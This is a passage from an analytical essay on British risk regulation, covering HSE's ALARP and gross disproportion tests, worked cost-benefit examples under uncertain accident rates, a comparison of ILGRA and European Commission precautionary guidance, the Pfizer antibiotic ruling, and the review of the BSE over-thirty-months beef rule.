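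The guidance then suggests a response to each source of concern. If a risk falls unfairly on one group, officials can direct protection to that group. If people lack control, officials can let them give informed consent or ensure the regulator has enough power and money to act for them. If fear is out of proportion to the evidence, the Treasury advises that the government may need to reassure people without tightening the controls. This partly answers the objection about wasted spending, because officials can take a concern seriously without making firms pay for unnecessary equipment. After BSE, though, such reassurance is credible only if officials also publish the evidence and admit the gaps in it.

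A later review put more emphasis on limiting regulation. In March 2011 the government asked Ragnar Löfstedt, a specialist in risk management, to propose ways of simplifying health and safety law, according to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). His report, *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (Löfstedt, 2011), came out that November. Its guiding principle was that regulation should depend on risk and not on hazard, according to Brightmine's *Review of Löfstedt report on health and safety regulation*. That principle is hard to reconcile with paragraph 94 if HSE gives so much weight to frightening consequences that their likelihood hardly matters. It fits better with HSE's use of concern to identify people who bear an unfair share of a real risk.

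Löfstedt also wanted to encourage debate about risk in society, so that everyone would understand it better. HSM's *Taking a fresh look at health & safety* reported that this part of the review won much praise. Debate is more likely to help if it starts before an accident, because in the weeks after a disaster like Lyme Bay, ministers have to respond to the concern that already exists.

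## Weighing cost against a risk that cannot be estimated

HSE still considers cost after it has invoked the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 United Nations definition that HSE quotes in R2P2, scientific doubt is no reason to postpone "cost effective measures", so a precaution has to be worth its cost. The ALARP test is difficult to apply here because it compares cost with risk, and HSE invokes the principle where nobody can estimate the risk.

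In paragraph 20 of Appendix 3, HSE says that the comparison should have "a transparent bias on the side of health and safety". Whoever makes the comparison must argue for the size of this bias given all the circumstances, including how much precaution they warrant. HSE leans towards stricter measures where knowledge is poor or the harm could be irreversible, but in paragraph 100 it requires the bias to reflect "a proper judgement of the degree of caution needed", so doubt alone does not justify unlimited spending.

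A regulator can learn from these paragraphs which side to favour, but not by how much. To set a spending limit, the regulator also needs a value for each death prevented and a multiple by which cost may exceed benefit.

### The value of preventing a fatality

In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, a figure it took from the appraisal of road schemes. The value reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk. If the average person would pay £10 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, 100,000 people would together pay £1 million for a change that prevents one death on average. The figure is not the value of any particular person's life, or the compensation due for losing it.

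HSE doubled the figure for cancer deaths because it believed people would pay more to avoid them, and it planned research to check this. In paragraph 103, HSE suggests higher values for any risk that people are highly averse to, but in Appendix 3 it applies a premium only to cancer. A death in a factory explosion therefore counts the same as a death in a car crash, and any extra weight has to come from the multiple.

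The current figure, in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, is £2,264,000 for each fatal injury in 2025 prices. The human cost is £1,694,000 of this, and the rest is financial, such as lost output. Some of the increase since 2001 is inflation. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, which covers calculations by firms, still gives a 2003 value of £1,336,800, doubled for cancer. A firm that used that value without updating it would value each death about 40% lower than HSE now does.

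Even the current figure is approximate. HSE's *Costs to Britain of workplace fatalities and self-reported injuries and ill health* says that the uncertainty in its prices and assumptions cannot be quantified, but is expected to be considerable for human costs. HSE therefore recommends sensitivity analysis.

### Disproportion factors

The multiple is called the disproportion factor. If a measure's benefits are worth £50,000 and the factor is 3, a firm can refuse the measure on grounds of cost only if it costs more than £150,000.

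The courts have given no authoritative guidance on what counts as gross disproportion, and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors started from factors that HSE gave to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations suggests at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks that are almost broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable region. But the checklist calls a factor above 10 "unlikely". A firm near that boundary therefore cannot tell whether it may refuse a measure that costs 15 times its benefit.

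HSE increases the factor with the risk because the Court of Appeal held in *Edwards* that cost should carry less weight as risk grows. HSE adds that a higher factor partly makes up for imprecise estimates. But it acknowledges that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely, severe accidents. The factor depends on the risk, so nobody can be sure which factor to use for these accidents.

### A plant with an unknown accident rate

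Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would kill 50 people. The plant will run for 20 years, and the best that analysts can say is that the annual probability of the accident lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. At £1 million for each death, and without discounting, the value of removing the risk is:

50 deaths × £1 million × 20 years × annual probability

| Annual probability | Value of removing the risk | Spending limit with a factor of 2 | Spending limit with a factor of 10 |
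|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 | £10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 | £100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 | £1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | £1 million | £2 million | £10 million |

Changing the factor from 2 to 10 multiplies the limit by five, but moving from the lowest probability in the range to the highest multiplies it by 1,000. Consider a containment system that would remove the risk for £500,000. If the probability is 1 in a million, the system costs 500 times its benefit, so no factor in HSE's guidance would require it. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the benefit exceeds the cost, so the system is worth buying even without a factor. The choice between factors of 2 and 10 matters only if the probability is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000.

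The range also covers all three regions of the tolerability triangle, so the same plant could be broadly acceptable or intolerable depending on which probability the analyst picks. Under the 50-death criterion, the risk is intolerable if the accident is expected more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's guidance for hazardous installations puts the broadly acceptable boundary a hundred times lower, at one accident in 500,000 years.

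Choosing a middle value does not solve the problem, because there is more than one way to calculate it. An analyst who gives equal weight to the four probabilities in the table gets an average of about 1 in 3,600, which makes removing the risk worth £278,000. Another might take the midpoint in orders of magnitude, about 1 in 32,000, which makes it worth about £32,000. With a factor of 10, the first analyst would require the £500,000 system and the second would not, although both have the same evidence.

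HSE's example in the checklist is much more precise. It describes an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year at a plant with 25 years left to run. Preventing it is worth £9,283, and the firm might reasonably have to spend up to 10 times that amount, or about £93,000. But HSE warns in its guidance for hazardous installations that accident frequencies may be uncertain by an order of magnitude or more. If this explosion were ten times as likely, the limit would be about £930,000.

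Under the checklist's rule for such doubts, if an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost above the limit but less than three times it is not convincing evidence that the firm may refuse the measure. A £200,000 safety system at HSE's example plant would cost just over twice the limit, so the firm could not confidently reject it. The rule works well for modest errors, but with a thousandfold range of probabilities it effectively makes the firm use the highest one, and so determines how cautious the firm must be.

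Discounting has much less effect here. HSE's *Cost-benefits detailed analysis*, part of a 2026 consultation, discounted health effects by 1.5% a year and other effects by 3.5%. Over 20 years, the lower rate reduces the benefits in the table by about 14%. Discounting matters more for harm that appears decades later, and the checklist advises caution about rejecting a measure because of discounting over more than 50 years.

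### Good practice, safer designs and bans

HSE can often avoid this calculation by relying on good practice as a minimum. For example, a machine must have a guard even if someone uses the machine for only five minutes a year. HSE assumes that whoever established the practice weighed cost against risk correctly at the time, and that the practice is not out of date. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis are mainly for high hazards and complex or novel situations.

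A firm cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid good practice unless it shows "unequivocally" that its alternative is at least as effective. HSE also warns that a practice may not be good enough even if the whole industry follows it. This matters for new technologies, because firms that all adopt the same weak controls could otherwise claim to have set the standard.

A new hazard may have no good practice for firms to follow, so HSE also asks whether anyone needs to create the hazard. Under paragraph 84, it considers avoiding the hazard, for instance with a safer substance or an inherently safer design, before reducing the risk. Under paragraph 85, a firm is not entitled to pursue an activity just because controls exist, particularly where the risk is very uncertain.

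HSE's example is the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, which it said it would not license in Britain. If the cooling water in such a reactor turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up, producing more heat and steam, and run out of control. An inspector can reject the design for this reason without estimating how often the water will boil.

A firm that removes a hazard does not need to know how likely it was to cause harm, or how often a safeguard would have failed. But the firm can remove the hazard only if there is an acceptable alternative. HSE accepts that it may have to allow more dangerous components if nothing else will make a product essential to the business.

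Where no control is reliable enough, HSE considers a ban. One of its examples is 2-naphthylamine, a chemical once used to make dyes. It is a potent carcinogen, and because it can turn directly from a solid into a vapour, it is very difficult to keep workers from breathing it in. Regulations banned its manufacture and use in 1967, and later laws kept the ban. By 2001 modern equipment might have made exposure easier to control, but the Health and Safety Commission judged that the effort would be disproportionate when industry already had alternatives.

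This example illustrates a hazard that is too hard to control, but it doesn't illustrate scientific uncertainty well because the danger was well established. It also shows that cost can favour a ban. Once there were substitutes, society lost little by banning the chemical, while using it safely would have required expensive controls that might still have failed. Similarly, regulations banned the most dangerous lead glazes in pottery, and makers could switch to glazes that release much less lead into the body.

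A ban on a suspected carcinogen with no substitute would be harder to justify. The regulator would have to weigh the loss of the chemical's uses against a danger that may not exist. A ban may also not be enough if it comes late. Asbestos was already in many buildings when it was banned, so people still had to remove it before demolition.

### Risks that precautions create

Precautions can cause harm themselves. Paragraph 100 gives the example of a ban on one solvent that leads firms to use a more hazardous one. Extraction fans that protect workers from fumes may blow the fumes towards neighbours. HSE therefore compares the reduction in the original risk with any increase in other risks.

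Under its guidance for inspectors, if the new risk comes from the same hazard, as with the fumes, the firm subtracts it from the benefit of the precaution. If it comes from a different hazard, the firm must control it separately. For example, protective platforms on scaffolding, called fans, catch falling tools before they hit passers-by, but workers can fall while installing the fans. The firm should install the fans and make the work on them as safe as is reasonably practicable, unless the danger to the workers would still be greater than the danger to passers-by when both are properly controlled.

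A firm has to consider only the risks it can control. A railway company, for example, need not work out whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous than trains. HSE leaves that question to government. This keeps the firm's task manageable, but government then has to check that many separate precautions are not making people less safe overall.

Uncertainty makes these comparisons harder too. Suppose the chemical plant could remove its risk by replacing its storage tank with frequent small deliveries, but the extra lorry journeys would kill one person every 500 years on average. The accident would kill 50 people, so the deliveries would save lives overall only if the accident's annual probability is above 1 in 25,000, which is well inside the range. A bias towards safety cannot decide between the two options, because people could die either way.

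Road deaths are also much easier to estimate than the risk of a rare explosion, and this difference could distort the decision in either direction. An analyst might ignore the explosion because nobody can put a reliable number on it, or ignore the road deaths because they seem ordinary. The comparison is fair only if the analyst is equally cautious about both.

### Whether cost tests defeat precaution

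A critic could argue that any cost test defeats the purpose of the precautionary principle. A regulator invokes the principle because nobody can estimate the likelihood of harm, but the test requires that estimate. The firm will usually supply the estimate, since it knows the plant best and has the most to gain from a low figure. The firm in the example could choose a likelihood of 1 in a million and refuse any measure that cost more than £10,000, without any error in its arithmetic. The test will also tend to favour rejecting a measure because the cost comes from a supplier's quotation while the benefit is a conjecture.

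Irreversible harm adds to the difficulty, because the amount people would pay for slightly safer roads is a poor guide to what society would give up to avoid a loss it could never repair. Multiplying the road figure by the number of deaths leaves that difference out.

HSE's rules partly address this criticism. Under the checklist, a firm cannot rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone to prove that it has done enough, or use one to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. The firm must also show that the inputs are cautious, so it cannot simply choose 1 in a million.

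HSE's guidance for hazardous installations goes further. Its uncertainty condition for invoking the precautionary principle is met when HSE cannot confidently rule out a particular measure by comparing costs and benefits, rather than when it cannot continue with the assessment as a whole. This is a better safeguard because a firm cannot use a lack of knowledge as a reason for doing nothing.

Inspectors still have to consider cost when they judge whether a measure looks reasonable at first sight, and they should, because a regulator that ignored cost would have no reason not to ban every activity that might cause serious harm. The criticism is therefore a strong objection to using a single, unsupported probability, but a much weaker one to considering cost at all.

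### Whether an unstated bias encourages waste

Critics on the other side fear that HSE's approach makes firms spend too much. If neither the courts nor HSE will say how large the bias should be, a firm cannot know when it has done enough. It may install one more system to avoid an argument, and an inspector has little reason to object, since people blame regulators for accidents much more often than for unnecessary expense. HSE currently values preventing a death at £2.26 million, so a factor of 10 allows a firm to spend £22.6 million to prevent one death on average. If the firm has also overstated the probability tenfold out of caution, the true figure is £226 million, which could prevent 100 deaths if spent on measures that cost £2.26 million per death prevented.

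Nuclear regulation offers some support for this. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's interim report (2025) said that the way firms and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and a reluctance to challenge decisions, which affects costs and time. Many of those it consulted wanted a re-evaluation of how ALARP works in practice. *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025), from the think tank Policy Exchange, noted that the taskforce's final report was extremely critical of "gold-plating" in some areas. These judgements concern one industry and do not show how much of the spending was wasteful or how much of it followed from the gross disproportion test.

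Conventional cost-benefit analysis would limit such spending by rejecting any measure that costs more than it is worth. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, try to resolve the apparent conflict between this rule and the ALARP principle. One possible way to reconcile them is to treat the disproportion factor as an allowance for whatever the calculation leaves out, such as uncertainty in the estimates or the public's particular aversion to disasters. An analyst who has already included these should then use a smaller factor.

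HSE's rules also prevent some waste. Firms need not pay for "deluxe" measures where standard ones would do, and they can deduct savings from the cost, such as those from less damage to the plant. Paragraph 20 calls for the bias to be transparent, so an inspector who demands a costly measure should be able to say what factor the demand implies and why. If inspectors did this consistently, firms could compare decisions and challenge those that seemed excessive.

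The Taskforce wanted the government to go further and issue statutory directions on how to interpret ALARP, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government expects to complete all the Taskforce's reforms by the end of 2027. Policy Exchange reports that the Prime Minister has also promised to extend the approach to other infrastructure.

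A fixed factor would make decisions more predictable at plants whose accident rates are well understood, but would help much less at the plant in the example. If the law set the factor at 10, the firm and the inspector could still disagree about the £500,000 system, because one might assume a probability of 1 in a million and the other 1 in 1,000. They would do better to work backwards from the cost. With that factor, the firm must install the system if the annual probability is above 1 in 20,000, so the experts need only judge whether the evidence can rule out a probability that high.

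## British guidance on precaution compared with the European Commission's

R2P2's test for precaution applied only to HSE's work. Other British departments regulated pesticides, medicines and food, and much of the law they applied came from the European Union (EU). Two documents offered officials a common approach: the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*, published on 2 February 2000, and ILGRA's 2002 guidance for British departments. ILGRA described its policy as "broadly consistent with" the Commission's. The documents agree on most principles but differ over who has to prove what, how to proceed when evidence is missing, and how readily to ban a product.

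### Trade law and Whitehall

The Commission, which proposes EU laws, wrote its guidance in response to ministers from the member states, who urged it in April 1999 to develop clear guidelines on the precautionary principle. The EU's founding treaty mentioned the principle only once, in connection with the environment, and did not define it.

The Commission also had to satisfy its trading partners. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement, members' rules on food safety and on animal and plant health must have a scientific basis. Article 5.7 of the agreement makes an exception where the evidence is insufficient, but the WTO's appeal body ruled that a country must meet all of four conditions to use it. The country may adopt a measure only if the scientific information is insufficient, and must base it on the pertinent information available. To keep the measure, the country must seek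 the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

The EU had already lost a WTO case over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European Commission therefore argued that its use of the precautionary principle complied with WTO rules, and that every member was entitled to choose its own level of protection. It also promised to stop governments from using precaution as "a disguised form of protectionism". A press report summarised by European Sources Online in *The European Commission unveiled its long-awaited policy paper on the precautionary principle* (2000) said the paper defended the principle against attacks from industry, the United States and the WTO.

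ILGRA's task was more domestic than the Commission's. In December 1998 ministers endorsed a report that gave ILGRA the job of developing a consistent policy on precaution, and the government repeated the commitment in a 1999 white paper on sustainable development. HSE was closely involved, and the guidance gave an HSE email address for comments. ILGRA also hoped to inform Britain's position in treaty negotiations, but its main readers were officials who had to make decisions. This probably explains why it went into more detail than the Commission about how to make them.

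### The main terms side by side

| Question | R2P2 | ILGRA | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers precaution? | Good reason to expect serious harm, and too much uncertainty to assess it | Good reason to expect harm to people, animals, plants or the environment, and too much uncertainty to assess it | Signs of danger that may breach the chosen level of protection, and too much uncertainty to determine the risk |
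| Who decides? | HSE, or ministers where new regulations are needed | Departments, answerable to the political process | Political authorities, after a scientific evaluation |
| What level of protection? | Within the limits of the tolerable, then as low as reasonably practicable | No fixed level | The high level the EU chooses |
| How does cost count? | A firm may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate | Costs and benefits inform the decision, and a ban is a last resort | Authorities compare costs and benefits, but health outweighs economic considerations |
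| Who has the burden of proof? | The duty holder, if it wants to do less | A presumption that it moves towards whoever creates the hazard | Business, where products need prior approval; otherwise case by case |
| How long do measures last? | Until HSE reviews and revises them | Until a review finds reason to change them | Provisionally, until the science is good enough |

### What triggers precaution and who decides

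All three texts require both a reason to expect harm and a serious gap in the science. R2P2 also requires that the possible harm be serious, while the Commission asks whether the possible effects are compatible with the level of protection the EU has chosen. Suppose a new ingredient in baby food might cause a mild rash. R2P2's test probably wouldn't justify precaution, but the Commission's could if the EU had decided that baby food should carry almost no risk.

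The Commission is more demanding than ILGRA about the scientific work before a decision. It expects an attempt at all four parts of a risk assessment: identifying the hazard, describing how severe its effects are and at what dose, estimating people's exposure, and combining these into an estimate of the risk. It also expects scientists to report how reliable their assessment is and what they still do not know, and authorities to take account of a minority scientific opinion if the scientists who hold it are credible. ILGRA relies on peer review "as necessary" and does not say how to treat such minority opinions.

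The British guidance and the European Commission's both distinguish the precautionary principle from routine caution, such as a toxicologist's safety factors or an engineer's decision to make a bridge stronger than the calculations require. Officials need to know about such margins, because otherwise they may add their own allowance for uncertainty that the scientists have already covered.

Neither body leaves the final decision to scientists. The Commission calls the choice of an acceptable risk "eminently political", and ILGRA quotes a similar resolution by EU leaders at Nice in December 2000. Under R2P2, HSE makes many such judgements itself, within limits it based partly on earlier political decisions, such as the one on Canvey Island.

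### Building scenarios

ILGRA's main addition to R2P2 is its account of credible scenarios. It reproduces HSE's diagram of uncertainty almost unchanged and, like HSE, fills gaps in the evidence with assumptions. But HSE's range of scenarios begins at a "most likely" worst case, whereas ILGRA asks officials to construct several scenarios including, where possible, both the most likely and the worst. A minister can then see how much of the case for a measure depends on pessimistic assumptions.

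Officials then assess each scenario in the usual way, by comparing the advantages and disadvantages of possible measures. If they cannot give something a monetary value, they describe it in words and keep it in the assessment. ILGRA intended the results to inform the decision, not determine it.

The assumptions should err on the side of caution, especially where harm would be irreversible, but ILGRA also requires them to be proportionate and consistent. A department that assumed the worst case for one pesticide and a moderate case for a very similar one would have to explain why. These checks go beyond R2P2 and are useful, but a department can't use them to decide which scenario to act on when the mildest and the most severe require different measures.

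The Commission has no equivalent method. In an annex, it suggests that a prudent approach to poor data "could be to opt for the worst-case hypothesis". It acknowledges that combining several such hypotheses will exaggerate the risk, but accepts this in return for some assurance that the risk will not be underestimated. This exaggeration is the stacking problem from the solvent example. ILGRA's approach is better here because a range of scenarios shows the effect of the pessimistic assumptions, which a single worst case hides. A 2017 brief from the Commission's science policy service, *The Precautionary Principle*, includes an adapted version of ILGRA's diagram.

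### Protection, cost and bans

The Commission begins with a level of protection and asks what measures would achieve it. Authorities must consider less restrictive alternatives, such as reducing exposure or tightening controls, but only those that provide equivalent protection. They must not aim for zero risk. They should compare the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing, and may consider whether the public would accept each option. Citing the EU's courts, the Commission adds that public health should have greater weight than economic considerations, but it does not specify how much greater.

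ILGRA adopts the Commission's requirement to compare costs and benefits, but not its rule that health comes first. It wants departments to give "full weight to economic, social and environmental factors". R2P2 falls between the two. Its gross disproportion test favours safety, as the Commission does, but also lets a firm show that a measure costs too much.

ILGRA treats an outright ban as a last resort, after options such as public information, stronger enforcement and further research, whereas the Commission says that a ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. But ILGRA's position is less permissive than it sounds because, like R2P2, it prefers avoiding a hazard to adding safeguards later, particularly where the risk is very uncertain. If farmers could easily replace a suspect pesticide, for example, both British texts would support replacing it,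 and a ban might be the simplest way to achieve this.

### Who has to prove what

People often say that the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, which can mean either that a firm must supply the evidence about its product or that it must convince the regulator that the product is safe. ILGRA separates these duties. It generally expects whoever creates a hazard to provide at least the information needed for a decision, but how far the firm must also prove safety varies from one set of regulations to another.

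ILGRA illustrates this with two British licensing systems. Both were strict about the evidence companies had to supply, but they differed in who assessed the risks and made the main argument. An applicant for a nuclear site licence did both, and the regulator then challenged the applicant to explain why the risks could not be lower. When a manufacturer sought approval for a pesticide, the regulator did the assessment and had to demonstrate that the product was acceptably safe.

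ILGRA makes an exception for research that would benefit society but that no private firm is likely to do. Its examples are studies of the harmful effects of climate change and broad searches for medicines that might treat a major disease. Departments may have to fund this work themselves.

The Commission's default is different and depends on whether the law requires approval before sale. Where it does, as it did for medicines, pesticides and food additives, the authorities treat a product as dangerous until the business has done the required scientific work. For other products, a consumer, a campaign group or a public authority may have to demonstrate the danger. An authority can place the burden of proof on the producer in a particular case, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule.

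For a product that needs no approval, such as a new type of children's paint, a British department following ILGRA would presume that the manufacturer should at least provide the data, whereas an authority following the Commission's text would first have to justify asking for it. R2P2 is closer to ILGRA, since the gross disproportion test puts the burden of proof on the duty holder. But that test concerns how much a firm must do about a risk, not who should investigate whether the risk exists.

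### Whether measures must be provisional

The Commission treats precautionary measures as provisional, as Article 5.7 requires for food, animal and plant health, but they have no fixed expiry date. Authorities may keep them as long as the science remains inadequate and the risk seems too high to impose on society, which could be a very long time if nobody does the research. The Commission therefore requires research to continue, and says that authorities should not use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse excessive delay.

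ILGRA wants departments to review their decisions actively, but does not call the measures provisional. It suggests that officials consider promising a review when they are confident that research will reduce the uncertainty within a fixed time. R2P2 has a weaker equivalent in its final stage, when HSE evaluates what its decision has achieved. A department that follows ILGRA's suggestion gives industry a date to plan for, which the Commission's approach does not do.

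### Pfizer and the limits of the principle

The EU's Court of First Instance considered these ideas in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99), decided on 11 September 2002. For years farmers had added low doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, for example through food. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Pfizer asked the court to annul the ban.

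Some strong evidence supported Pfizer's position. In July 1998 the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm. The committee thought a full risk assessment was impossible until someone measured how much resistance was passing from livestock to people. Days later, Denmark produced a study on live rats that offered new evidence of such a transfer, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new.

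The court upheld the ban. According to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprinted the court's press release, the judges largely reaffirmed the principles in the Commission's paper. They also set several limits:

- An authority may not act on "mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified, or aim for zero risk.
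- It must first obtain a scientific assessment that is as thorough as the urgency allows.
- It may depart from its experts' opinion, but only after a careful and impartial examination that includes the experts' reasoning.

Olivier Segnana's commentary on the judgment, also called *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that an authority's reasons for rejecting expert advice must be at least as scientific as the advice. This requirement limits political discretion without handing the decision to the experts, who have no democratic mandate.

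The judges were more lenient about the substance of the Council's decision, and would have overturned its view of the evidence only for a manifest error. Pfizer argued that doctors in Denmark were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics would be available, and that the resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. The court replied that resistance was a worldwide problem and virtually irreversible, that doctors needed several antibiotics to choose from, and that protecting especially vulnerable patients was a legitimate aim.

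The court was also flexible about procedure. It held that the Council should normally have obtained a proper expert opinion on the rat study, but excused the omission because the Council already knew enough to judge the study. In a parallel case brought by another manufacturer, Alpharma, it allowed a ban on the antibiotic bacitracin zinc without a specific opinion from the committee, because the Council could rely on what scientists knew about similar antibiotics. HSE and ILGRA similarly accept an argument from analogy as a good reason to expect harm.

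*Pfizer* therefore restricts how an authority reasons much more than what it may decide. The judgment offers little protection to a firm whose product is probably harmless if the authority has studied the evidence and explained its fears. In *What Price Safety?*, Giandomenico Majone (2002) saw a legitimate but limited role for the precautionary principle, for instance where irreversible damage is imminent, and expected the Commission's wider promotion of it to fail or have undesirable consequences. Virginiamycin only partly fits his example, because resistance was hard to reverse but the committee had seen no immediate danger.

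### British policy since 2020

ILGRA's guidance was still in use nearly two decades later. In January 2020 the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which examines the evidence behind proposed British regulations, published a note on what it expects when a department relies on precaution. RPC (2020) refers departments to ILGRA's guidance for the policy and leaves them to decide whether to invoke the principle. The committee can comment on the evidence for that decision but does not give a proposal a failing grade on those grounds.

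The note organises ILGRA's guidance into four stages: evidence of harm, whether the harm would be irreversible or otherwise grave enough, the level of scientific uncertainty, and review. At the first stage, the RPC ranks ILGRA's three ways of showing good reason, with direct evidence of harm first, evidence from similar products or activities second, and theory last. This ranking makes sense for familiar products, but it makes precaution harder to justify for new technologies, because a theoretical explanation may be all that anyone has before the harm occurs.

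The RPC also says that departments should make every effort to reduce uncertainty before turning to the precautionary principle. Taken alone, this would conflict with ILGRA's aim of preventing "paralysis by analysis", but the RPC's note allows departments to act if they are unlikely to be able to assess the risk before it is too late to intervene effectively. The RPC also expects good monitoring and suggests that departments may need to review a measure sooner than the usual five years.

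Parliament has since written precaution into law for environmental policy. The *Environment Act 2021* lists five environmental principles, including "the precautionary principle, so far as relating to the environment". A duty in force since 1 November 2023 requires ministers making policy in England to have "due regard" to the UK government's *Environmental principles policy statement* (2022), which explains how to apply the principles. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the duty also covers policies whose main purpose is not environmental, and that people can challenge a breach through judicial review. Ministers must properly consider the statement, but they need not choose the most cautious option. The duty does not replace ILGRA's guidance for dangers to workers.

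The campaign group Green Alliance (2023) thought the final statement was somewhat better than the draft but complained of a shift towards a less rigorous interpretation of precaution. In February 2025 the Office for Environmental Protection, a public watchdog, published a review of the duty with eight recommendations, none of which would redefine the principle. The Office was broadly positive about the preparations but said it was too early to judge the effect on policy.

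In its *Government response to the Office for Environmental Protection review of implementation* (May 2025), the UK government did not commit to amending the statement. It also declined to require departments to publish their assessments, partly to give ministers a "safe space" for advice. This is hard to reconcile with ILGRA's view that openness is critical whenever a department invokes the principle. If a department does not publish its assumptions, outsiders cannot tell whether it has assumed too much harm or too little. The government planned to finish its own review of the duty by November 2025 and a wider review of the Act in late 2026.

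### Virginiamycin under each text

Virginiamycin would have met both triggers, because there was a sound explanation of how resistance could reach people and the EU's own committee had said that no one could fully assess the risk. The two texts could still lead to different decisions if a ban were expensive.

Suppose a ban would cost farmers £40 million a year and remove the risk completely. Allowing the antibiotic only on a vet's prescription would cost £8 million a year and remove 80% of the risk. Officials construct two scenarios, in which resistance kills either 2 people a year (the most likely case) or 200 (the worst). These numbers are invented. At HSE's 2001 value of £1 million for each death prevented, the annual comparison is:

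| Measure | Cost | Benefit, most likely case | Benefit, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription only | £8 million | £1.6 million | £160 million |
| Going further, to a full ban | £32 million more | £0.4 million more | £40 million more |

The Commission's text leads naturally to a ban. The prescription rule is less restrictive, but it leaves a fifth of the risk in place and so does not provide equivalent protection. To choose it, the EU would have to openly accept a lower level of protection.

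A British department following ILGRA would have more freedom. In the most likely case, the ban costs £32 million more than the prescription rule and prevents one more death every two and a half years. The department could reasonably choose the prescription rule, require Pfizer to fund resistance monitoring, and promise a review after three years. R2P2 would support the same choice in that case, because the prescription rule costs five times its benefit, which is within a disproportion factor of 10, while going further to a ban costs 80 times the added benefit.

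In the worst case, even a plain comparison of costs and benefits supports a ban. That case deserves considerable weight under ILGRA's guidance, because resistance is hard to reverse and the monitoring might detect it too late. A department could therefore defend either decision, depending on how seriously it took the worst case. In reality, the Council left four other antibiotics available as growth promoters, so the ban probably cost farmers much less than in this example. Britain supported the ban in court.

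## Setting provisional controls and deciding when to relax them

A precaution adopted when the science is uncertain may turn out to be stricter or weaker than the hazard warrants, so a regulator has to review it. Unlike the European Commission, HSE does not call its precautions provisional, but it undertakes to review all its decisions. To avoid "paralysis by analysis" (paragraph 108 of R2P2), HSE has to act on some assumptions that later evidence may overturn.

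### What HSE undertakes to review

HSE reviews each decision "after a suitable interval" (paragraphs 115 to 117). It asks whether the controls had the intended effect, whether its assumptions were appropriate, and whether new knowledge, better technology or a change in societal concerns calls for a different decision. The full effect may take years to appear, so HSE may begin by checking only whether firms have introduced the controls. It also encourages firms to monitor their own progress so that it can use their data later. Paragraph 124 adds that people tolerate a risk expecting someone to check periodically that it is still as low as reasonably practicable.

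HSE gives no test for loosening a control. It asks whether earlier decisions "need to be modified", which could mean loosening or tightening controls, but its examples are all of tightening. In paragraph 117 it suggests that better knowledge may justify a higher standard, and in paragraph 124 it gives the example of checking whether "further or new control measures" are necessary.

Paragraph 100 is a more direct obstacle, because it requires HSE's options to maintain or improve standards of health and safety. Section 1(2) of the 1974 Act imposes this duty where new regulations replace older laws, and HSE extended the principle to all its policies. If "standards" means the protection people receive, HSE can drop a control once the danger has gone, since nobody becomes less safe. But it could not drop a control that still removes a tiny risk at enormous cost, even though the gross disproportion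 test would let a firm refuse the same control if it were new.

### Cattle over thirty months

The British government faced this problem with its most expensive BSE control. In 1996, after scientists linked BSE to vCJD, the government banned the sale of beef from cattle older than thirty months. FeedNavigator's *UK readies to change OTM ruling on BSE* (2003) reported that fewer than 100 of almost 180,000 cattle with BSE had fallen ill by that age. Infected cattle are most dangerous to eat in the months before they show symptoms, so the age limit kept most of the dangerous animals out of food without anyone having to identify them.

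The rule cost £300 million to £400 million a year, according to the Food Standards Agency's *The review of the OTM rule* (2005). In December 2000 the Agency recommended waiting until at least January 2002 to decide whether to admit cattle by year of birth, and deciding then only if BSE continued to decline. It began a full review in July 2002.

The Agency kept the science separate from the judgement about cost. Researchers at Imperial College modelled the risk under the supervision of an expert group, and staff at the Veterinary Laboratories Agency built a second model of the British risk to check for discrepancies. The government's advisory committee on BSE then examined the results. A different group, with members from industry, the veterinary profession and consumer organisations, weighed the risk against cost and practicality. The Agency's board considered that group's report in public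 and advised ministers.

In July 2003 the Agency estimated that replacing the rule with BSE tests would cause less than one additional case of vCJD over 60 years, or about two and a half in the worst case (FoodNavigator, *End to OTM rule?*, 2003). In *Assessment of the risk posed by bovine spongiform encephalopathy in cattle* (2003), Ferguson and Donnelly calculated 0.04 additional deaths, even under the pessimistic assumption that vCJD would eventually kill 5,000 people. They put the uncertainty in their estimate at more than fortyfold.

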